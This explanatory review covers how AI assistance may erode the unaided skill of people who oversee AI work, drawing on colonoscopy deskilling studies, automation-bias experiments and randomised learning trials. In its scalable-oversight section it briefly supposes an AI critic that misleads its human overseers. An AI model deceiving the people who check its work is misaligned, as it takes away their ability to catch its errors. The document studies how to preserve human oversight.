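# Fading AI assistance to keep human overseers competent

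## What is fading assistance, and why might an overseer need it?

Fading assistance means deliberately giving a person less help as they become more competent. Teachers and coaches have long worked this way. People now use AI systems to help them check the work of other AI systems, and fading that help might keep them able to judge the work themselves.

Suppose a software engineer reviews changes to a company's code. One AI system writes most of the changes, and a second, the critic, lists the faults it finds in each one. The engineer reads the list, looks over the code, and approves the change or sends it back. This goes well for a year. Then the critic goes out of service, or the company rebuilds part of its software in a way the critic does not cover, and the engineer has to review alone. The year's records show only how well the engineer and the critic did together, so nobody knows how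 well the engineer will do without it.

Most of this case already happens in practice. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. One employee had not written any code for about five months. The loss of the critic is hypothetical. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) start from almost the same scenario and ask what establishes that the staff can still recognise the errors that matter.

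Some evidence suggests that human review is already declining. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted the comments that human reviewers left on code in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. These counts measure reviewers' attention rather than their skill. The median regular contributor was also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have had too much to read.

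An overseer, like this engineer, is a person responsible for judging an AI system's output or actions and for correcting or stopping them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways an overseer can reduce harm. In a handover, the overseer takes over the task when the AI fails. In error detection, the overseer spots bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the overseer relies on the AI when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, well enough that the pair does better than either would alone.

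Assistance means any AI help with the task, including answers, hints, critiques, alerts and highlighted regions. Unaided performance is how well the person does the task without any of this help.

People can perform poorly without AI because they have lost a skill through disuse (deskilling) or because they never acquired it, having had assistance from the start (never-skilling). Berzin and Topol (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, list both among the risks to doctors, along with mis-skilling, which is picking up the AI's errors and biases. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* contrasts experienced surgeons, who can treat the AI's recommendation as a second opinion and test it against years of cases, with trainees, who may have nothing to test it against and so use it as their framework for thinking about the case.

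Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, is a separate problem from deskilling. It can affect a competent reviewer on the first day with a new tool. Gan and Gan, citing a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, note that experts show it too and that neither training nor instructions have prevented it. Switching the critic off would show which problem a reviewer has, because one who had only been deferring to it should recover quickly, while a deskilled one would not.

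### Bainbridge's irony of automation

The worry is much older than AI critics. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in process plants and flight decks, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to AI agents.

The argument begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and so automates everything that can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill in controlling the plant and in diagnosing the fault, and both skills decay without use. The operator's timing becomes less precise, and knowledge they rarely use becomes hard to recall. An experienced operator who has since only monitored the machine may therefore "now be an inexperienced one". Takeovers also require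 more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong and the right actions are unusual ones, but the operator's skill has declined from lack of practice.

Operators also lose touch with the present state of the plant. Bainbridge observed that people who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who answers an alarm after hours of passive watching has no such preparation.

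Bainbridge also doubted that the operator could monitor well, for two reasons. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display where very little happens. The second reason is more fundamental. The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator, yet asks the operator to confirm that the decisions are good, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator can at most judge whether they look broadly acceptable. Of all the paper's points, this one matters most for people who oversee very capable AI.

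The argument also covers never-skilling, decades before the present debate. Former manual operators still watched over the automated plants of the time, which therefore depended on skills that later generations would never acquire. The final step is that the most successful systems, where people rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in training, because the work itself no longer provides any.

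Bainbridge supported the argument with scattered studies but did not measure decline, and the argument applies imperfectly to code review. A plant operator may go months without touching the controls, while the engineer still reads code every day and leaves only the search for faults to the critic. Losing that practice may still be enough to weaken the engineer's skill. In a colonoscopy study that Gan and Gan cite, doctors' unaided detection of precancerous growths fell after AI became routine, though the study was observational.

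### Why good assisted results can hide a loss

Psychologists distinguish performance from learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what an observer can measure during or right after practice. Performance fluctuates, while learning is the relatively permanent change that still shows after a period of disuse or in a new setting.

Learning can occur without any visible improvement in performance. In a 1930 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork retell, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found food at the end each time and made fewer and fewer errors. Another group found no food until day 11, and until then did no better than rats that never got any. Once the food appeared, that group's errors dropped almost at once to about the level of the group that had been fed throughout, which showed that the rats had been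 learning the maze all along. Performance can also improve during practice without much of the gain lasting. People tend to mistake a good practice session for good learning, and so come to prefer conditions that teach them less.

With an AI critic there is a further complication, because the score now belongs to the person and the tool jointly. Some invented numbers show how much this can conceal. Suppose the critic catches a share $c$ of serious bugs, the engineer alone would catch a share $u$, and their misses are independent. Together they catch

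$$1 - (1-c)(1-u).$$

With $c = 0.90$ and $u = 0.60$, the pair catches 96%. If the engineer's own rate halves over the year, to 30%, the pair still catches 93%, a drop that ordinary variation could easily mask. If the critic has meanwhile improved to 95%, the joint figure rises to 96.5%, the company's best result yet, even though the reviewer has lost half their skill. Each point of change in $u$ moves the joint score by only $1-c$ points, so the better the critic, the less one can learn about the person from the joint score. These figures also assume that the reviewer and the critic miss things independently, which is generous, because a reviewer with automation bias stops looking wherever the critic flags nothing.

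Gan and Gan build an economic model of the same mechanism. Their organisation foresees the loss of skill and weighs the cost of keeping people in practice against the cost of missed errors. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the most informative checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for the one with the least informative checker. But the first organisation keeps up no routine practice, and when the checker first fails, it detects 21.5% of errors while the other detects 75.0%. These figures come from chosen parameters, not workplace data, and the gap shrinks to six points within ten periods because retraining starts at once. Still, the model shows that a sensible manager who looks only at cost could knowingly let people's skills decline.

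Professionals in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) recalled near-misses that they had never before connected with a loss of skill, as one would expect if their assisted work had been going well. Unaided performance is the measure that matters most for this subject, because having overseers work alone and scoring the result directly tests what they can do without assistance.

### Three ways to withdraw help

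Discussions of "taking the AI away" often run together three practices that differ in timing and purpose.

Fading is a training method in which AI help is withdrawn in stages. A new reviewer might start with the critic's full list of faults, later get only a hint that some file contains one, and finally get nothing. This is meant to prevent never-skilling by giving novices enough help to make progress, then removing it soon enough that they have to do the thinking. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, trace the pattern to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's account of learning, in which a human expert's support recedes as the learner becomes independent. They do not expect AI to recede in the same way. They think it can become a persistent support, and that learners then show independence in how deliberately they use it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that trainee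 doctors should perhaps have no access to AI tools in clinical care until they have basic competence. That proposal has the same purpose as fading but withholds AI first and introduces it later, so evidence that one schedule works is not evidence that the other does.

Intermittent withdrawal aims to prevent deskilling in people who already have the skill. The engineer might review one change in twenty without the critic, or work without it one day a fortnight. This differs from fading because the help returns at full strength afterwards and the unaided share need not change over a career. Bainbridge proposed a version of it, with hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or simulator practice where that suggestion seemed laughable. Gan and Gan report that in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to build manual flying into ordinary operations as well as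 training.

Delayed assistance takes place within a single case. The engineer reads the change and writes down a verdict before seeing the critic's list, which protects the independence of that one judgment. Mitchell and colleagues describe how anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), a theoretical paper, recommends such "prediction-first" designs for evaluative work, together with logs of the person's independent performance over time. Each first verdict can contribute to those logs, because it is a sample of what the person can do without the AI's opinion. The sample may slightly overstate or understate that ability, depending on the person. For example, someone who knows that the critic's list is coming may search less hard than someone who knows that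 it is not.

An organisation that confuses these can easily treat the wrong problem. Trainees who can't yet form a view gain little from being asked to record one. A veteran of twenty years doesn't need gradually diminishing hints, but may well need regular days without the tool.

### Why overseers get AI help at all

Overseers may need an AI critic because people cannot reliably judge some tasks alone. Withholding the critic would avoid the whole difficulty, but would leave overseers without that help. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on such tasks. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Developers have trained AI models largely on human ratings of their answers, which works because judging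 an answer is usually easier than producing one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to judge reliably, and that training would then exploit the raters' flaws. They therefore trained a model to write critiques of code for the raters to use. Other proposals help a human judge by having two AI systems argue opposite sides.

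That makes withdrawing assistance seem counterproductive, so it needs a justification. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) says a worker's own skill still matters when the AI fails, meets a case outside its domain, or is unavailable. Overseers also need their own skill because the AI helping them may be untrustworthy. Bowman and colleagues expect that overseers will have to extract reliable information from models that may be trying to mislead them. An overseer whose standards of judgment all come from an AI critic has little basis for detecting when that critic is misleading them.

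The question is whether withdrawing help preserves an overseer's judgment, for which skills, and how much it harms the work in the meantime. To answer the first part, researchers need to compare the later unaided performance of people who lost the help for a time with that of people who kept it throughout. While the help is withdrawn, overseers review real work more slowly and miss errors that the critic would have caught. When one participant in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* argued for manual practice time, another replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

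It is not obvious which skill an overseer should practise. The orthopaedic paper warns of a resident who becomes proficient at verifying answers without learning to generate them. That is a failure for a surgeon, but verifying answers is an overseer's job. Gan and Gan argue that an organisation can preserve the ability to check work without keeping every task that taught it, provided that simulations or designed exercises replace the lost practice. If they are right, the engineer may not need to resume writing code, and could instead practise finding faults in it without assistance. But that practice will not be enough if finding faults depends on having written a lot of code.

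## Do clinicians get worse at working without AI after using it?

The most direct evidence that clinicians get worse comes from Poland, where four endoscopy centres began using AI in colonoscopy at the end of 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often doctors found precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The rate fell by about a fifth. Two later studies, from Japan and Norway, found no such fall.

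### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and removes any found. The AI system at the Polish centres analysed the live video and marked suspected growths on the screen.

Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopy by the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, higher detection rates are associated with fewer bowel cancers after colonoscopy and fewer deaths from those cancers.

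The four centres were in a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, which switched the AI on for some dates and off for others. Patients who came for diagnostic colonoscopies got whichever setting applied that day. The doctors therefore still did many procedures without AI after it arrived, and Budzyń and colleagues compared these with procedures from the three months before. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

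Before they began using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.89). If the whole difference came from missed growths, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found at their detection rate a few months earlier.

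### What else changed that winter

The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or work without it, and it had no comparison centres that never got AI. The trial randomised only which days had AI after it was introduced. The before-and-after comparison therefore also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the autumn of 2021 and the following winter.

The doctors may also well have been seeing a different mix of patients in the second period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may not have been busier overall, since diagnostic patients were partly replacing screening ones. The median age in the unaided group fell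 from 62 to 59, which would tend to lower detection because adenomas are much more common in older people. The share of men rose, which should have raised detection. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both age and sex, but their model only recorded whether patients were under 60, and they did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of cases.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks some confounding probably remains. Zhou also notes that there is no measurement of how long each doctor took to withdraw the camera. Doctors do most of the inspection during withdrawal, so a change of pace could alter the detection rate without any change in skill.

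The results from the days with AI do not fit the deskilling account well. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, a factor of about 1.2. If the Polish doctors had kept their old ability and gained that much from AI, they would have found adenomas in about 34% of patients on AI days. They found them in 25.3%, which is below their old unaided rate, although the difference could be chance (odds ratio 0.80, 95% CI 0.63 to 1.02). Detection was therefore low both with and without AI, which would be easy to explain if the later patients had fewer adenomas. A loss of skill could also explain it if AI only partly made up for the loss, but in that case introducing AI did not benefit patients even when it was in use.

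Budzyń and colleagues go further and suggest, from the same figures, that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because using AI had already made the doctors who did the unaided colonoscopies less skilled. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether those doctors had used AI before.

The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest starting rate, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the centre with the lowest. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the physician Shazia Siddique interprets this as the best performers slipping most. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility of regression to the mean, in which a centre that has just had an unusually good quarter will probably have a more ordinary one next. Regression can explain which centre fell furthest, but it can't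 so easily explain why the average fell, since nobody had picked the starting period for its good results. But without the centre that started highest, the study's counts give a fall from 24.7% to 20.2%, which chance alone could produce in a sample this size.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises objections published after the study, emphasises the outcomes that did not significantly decline and argues that they are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same relative drop as in the detection rate, and the change narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). Detection of advanced adenomas held steady, and the doctors found cancers in six patients before and eight after. But these are rare, and large growths and cancers are easier to see, as Siddique notes, so a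 doctor whose attention had slipped would miss small growths first.

### The letters and the reply

The journal printed several letters about the study. In one with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the result is not a reason to retreat from AI. They describe it as skill reallocation. A doctor who can rely on AI to spot growths practises spotting less, and may use the spare attention to expose more of the lining or decide what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skill that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong, so they want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure where doctors' attention went, so it is unknown whether any of it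 shifted in this useful way.

Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried about technique. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when AI was on, and infer that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. They also raise the issue of sessile serrated lesions, growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas and aren't counted in the detection rate. Another correspondent, Kyle Lam, asks about the effect on less experienced endoscopists.

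In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss might be larger for serrated lesions, which take more mental effort to find, and that evidence on inexperienced doctors was scarce. They called the work hypothesis-generating, a weaker claim than the paper's title might suggest, and said that the field still has to determine whether the effect is genuine. Mori said much the same in June 2026, in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, and added that nobody yet has an established solution to deskilling.

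### Lost skill, lowered effort and wrong advice

Even if the fall was real and AI caused it, the doctors might have kept their skill at spotting adenomas but looked less carefully. Automation bias cannot explain the Polish result, because the AI was off in every procedure in the main comparison.

Lowered effort fits the Polish data better than lost skill. Skills decay through disuse, and these doctors had hardly stopped practising. They did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period against 795 in the first, even leaving out the initial procedures at each centre. It would be odd if three months of that undid decades of experience. Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is also largely about effort. They suppose that people who get used to decision support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite a mammography experiment in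 which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to preserve skill by taking AI away some of the time, because the Polish centres were in effect already doing so. The AI was off for 47% of procedures in the second period, a far larger share than the one code change in twenty that the engineer might review alone. If AI use did cause the fall, frequent unaided work failed to prevent it. Extra practice would also be the wrong remedy for doctors who still have the skill and are merely paying less attention.

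Researchers could fairly easily tell lost skill from lowered effort. They could ask the doctors to mark growths on recorded videos and tell them they would be scored. Doctors who had only relaxed would do about as well as before, while those who had lost skill would do badly even when trying hard. Records of withdrawal time would also help by showing whether doctors hurried on the days without AI.

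Automation bias can be far larger than any effect in the Polish data. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in a 2023 experiment with 27 radiologists, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews in detail. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images, and with each mammogram they saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers had actually chosen these ratings themselves. They made the first ten correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

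| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a manager who saw only those cases could not have told a novice from a veteran. When the advice was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced got fewer than half of the mammograms right. The gaps between scores with right and wrong advice probably overstate the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice, because right advice may have raised the scores in the middle column. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The figures also don't show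 any loss of skill, because a radiologist who went along with a wrong rating might well have rated the same mammogram correctly alone.

An AI can mislead people by flagging nothing as well as by flagging the wrong thing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If the engineer with the AI critic behaved like these readers, their own detection rate would drop by almost half on the bugs that the critic missed. The study was small, though, and its designers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

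Training does not reliably remove the problem. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

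### Later colonoscopy studies

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the centre's endoscopy rooms had AI, and the centre spread its patients equally between the rooms. The analysis matched 2,356 AI-assisted colonoscopies with the same number of unaided ones and covered 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived improved at unaided colonoscopy, while the rest showed no significant change. This is the best clinical evidence that unaided skill can grow while people use AI.

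*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong, because the study compared procedures with and without AI and had no comparison group of endoscopists who had never used it. Experienced endoscopists may improve over three years anyway, and those in the study might have improved more without AI. The editorial notes that developers of the AI system were on the study team and that no beginners took part. It also describes the Polish fall as concentrated among less experienced endoscopists, which might seem to reconcile the two results, but every doctor in the Polish study was highly experienced.

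A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a more serious worry. Endoscopists working without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas than those working with it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention towards trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. This harm would occur while the AI is in use and would not involve any loss of skill. But it casts doubt on using the detection rate to judge AI, since a tool that mostly helps doctors find tiny adenomas could raise the rate without preventing many cancers. The rate is more reliable when researchers compare unaided work with unaided work, as in the Polish study.

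In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) took the AI away after endoscopists had used it, which the Polish and Japanese researchers had not done. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The Norwegian quality registry uses this measure as a stand-in for the adenoma detection rate because it does not require a laboratory to identify the polyp.

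Seven of the endoscopists were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and was 36.3% after its removal. Their patients in the last phase were older and came for different reasons, and after adjustment there was no clear evidence that the endoscopists had kept any of the gain (odds ratio 1.03, 95% CI 0.79 to 1.34). The six experienced endoscopists had a rate of 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal, with no significant change at any point.

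Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the AI caused neither upskilling nor deskilling, but their data are also consistent with a modest loss of skill. For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the change from the first phase to the last extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would lower a rate of 28.3% to about 23%. These endoscopists also did not measurably benefit from the AI while using it. If they paid little attention to it, they were unlikely to become dependent on it, and their results may not apply to people who rely heavily on a tool.

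The inexperienced group's results are also hard to interpret because their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and trainees might be expected to improve over that time. An unchanged rate could mean that AI had no lasting effect, or that it held back progress they would otherwise have made, which would be a mild form of never-skilling. Pedersen and colleagues found no clear effect of time, which makes held-back progress less likely. But some trainees did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one only 14, so the study could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

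### Radiology, pathology and electrocardiograms

Outside colonoscopy, reviewers have found very few measurements of how well clinicians work without AI after a period of using it. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed 22 sources, of which six were interview studies and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. The sources cover specialties from radiology to psychiatry, so the worry is clearly widespread, but interviews cannot establish that anyone's skill has declined.

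*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews with 23 British clinicians, who distrusted the automated electrocardiogram readings they already had, welcomed better AI, and were concerned about deskilling. In a survey of American health workers that Scientific American cites, 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Neither source tested whether clinicians' skills had declined.

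Some figures cited as evidence of deskilling actually measure automation bias. Heudel's review of the risk of deskilling among physicians, *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, lists the Polish result alongside a 12% rise in false-positive recalls in radiology and a rate of diagnostic reversals above 30% in pathology. The radiology figure comes from readers who were given erroneous AI prompts, and the pathology figure comes from people who followed wrong advice under time pressure. Neither figure measures how these doctors perform once the AI is turned off.

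Sánchez distinguishes between these effects and searched specifically for studies of unaided performance after exposure to AI. The search found only the Polish study, which the review classes as an early signal. The search missed the Japanese and Norwegian studies, although both had come out before it began in July 2026. The review therefore makes the evidence look more one-sided than it is.

Claims that AI improves skill often rest on how well people perform while using it. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, had eight radiology residents score the severity of COVID-19 lung damage on chest X-rays. Each resident scored 50 images without AI, 50 with AI available on request, and 50 with the AI's scores always on display. When the AI was optional, they asked for it in 70% of cases. With AI, they made smaller errors and agreed more closely with one another,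 and they showed some ability to resist its larger mistakes. Savardi and colleagues call this improvement upskilling, but they did not test the residents afterwards without the AI, so the study measured what Soderstrom and Bjork call performance, not learning.

A training pilot comes closer to measuring learning. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), radiologists learned to recognise cleft lip and palate on prenatal ultrasound over four rounds of training and exams. Junior radiologists who trained with an AI system reached sensitivities of 86% to 90%, compared with 77% to 83% for those trained traditionally. This is evidence of better unaided skill only if they took the exams without the AI. They may not have, because the paper follows two juniors' answers case by case and describes the pair as working with and without AI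 support.

### Does unaided performance recover?

None of these studies measured whether clinicians who get worse at working without AI recover after it is removed. The Polish data end in March 2022, when the AI was still in use on some days. In Japan, the AI stayed in place throughout. Pedersen and colleagues removed the AI but did not test the endoscopists unaided during the months they were using it, so their unaided performance may have declined and then recovered, or it may never have declined.

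Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the doctors they studied may have got worse and then recovered, which would reconcile their result with the Polish one. On this view, doctors do worse without AI while they still use it for other patients, but recover once the AI is permanently removed. Lowered effort would produce this pattern, since a doctor who knows that the AI is not coming back has less reason to relax. But the decline in the Polish study may have come from a change in patients, in which case the doctors there had not got worse.

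To find out, researchers would need to test the same doctors without AI before they get it, at intervals while they use it, and several times after they lose it, alongside a group that never had it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. These trials would need to measure the effects that carry over from one period to the next, which are usually treated as a nuisance, because a hospital whose AI goes down needs to know whether its doctors will be back to their old standard in a day or in several months.

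## What do randomised experiments show once AI help is removed?

People who practise with an AI that gives them answers tend to do worse once it is removed than people who practised alone. Several randomised trials have found this, on tasks from fractions to programming. The harm is usually modest and seems to depend on how people use the AI. In one careful trial, the students with AI learned more than those without it.

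In each trial, researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without it. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a difference in scores can't come from something like the change in patients that made the Polish colonoscopy study hard to interpret.

The design compares two kinds of practice, so a lower score on that test does not show that the AI users got worse at anything. Both groups may have improved, the AI users by less. Someone who has stopped trying can also get the same score as someone who never learned the method. Researchers randomly assign who may use the AI, but participants decide how to use it, so comparing those who asked for hints with those who asked for answers is not a randomised comparison.

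### A maths assistant with and without limits

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised and sat a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and marks from both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

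During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a plain chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that usually gave students the answer if they asked. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give small hints and never the full solution. Those instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

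Students in the control classes, who had only notes, scored 28% in practice and 32% on the exam. GPT Base raised practice scores by 14 percentage points but lowered exam scores by 5 points, a 17% drop. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 36 points and left exam scores almost unchanged. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both assistants were successful. The students also misjudged the effects. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

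Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that GPT Base harmed students by teaching them its own mistakes, although GPT-4 answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. They looked at whether students did worse on exam problems when GPT Base tended to reason wrongly about the matching practice problem. The assistant's arithmetic errors hurt practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors, even though students should have been able to catch the arithmetic errors. The students had apparently just copied its answers. Current models would get nearly all of these problems right, which gives students even less reason to check.

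Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and had the correct solutions to work from. The trial cannot separate the effects of these two differences. But if wrong answers did little damage to exam results, withholding answers probably explains most of GPT Tutor's advantage over GPT Base. Even so, GPT Tutor only avoided harm, and its users learned no more than students with a textbook.

### Programmers learning a new library

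In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar trial with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code that used it, and debugging.

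The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). They were not significantly faster, although all of them finished the second task and four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice at fixing errors. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median programmer with AI.

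They then watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted them by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
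| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The engineer with the AI critic most resembles the people who had the AI check their code, and they got the lowest scores. But struggling programmers ask for more help with debugging, and they would probably have been slow and scored badly anyway. The groups are also tiny. The 86% comes from two people, so it is only weak evidence that someone can learn from AI-written code by asking about it afterwards.

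Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping the control group from using AI. In their first pilot, on a crowdworking platform, 35% of that group used it, and about 25% did in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. They then moved to another platform and checked the screen recordings. Other online trials may have the same problem if they rely on asking people not to use AI.

### Giving up sooner

People may not attempt a task even when they can do it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured this by giving people a button to skip a problem. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. The AI group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the assistant already had the solution to each problem, so people could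 get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. In the first experiment, for instance, pay did not depend on correct answers and there was no penalty for wrong ones, so skipping only saved effort.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
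| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a pretest taken before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, though it was again in the reading experiment.

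A skipped problem also counts as unsolved, so some of the loss in performance comes from people giving up. But the AI group also solved a smaller share of the problems they attempted, about 79% in the second experiment compared with about 83% for the control group. For reading, the figures were 83% and 90%. Some people who entered an answer may also have tried less hard, which skip rates don't measure.

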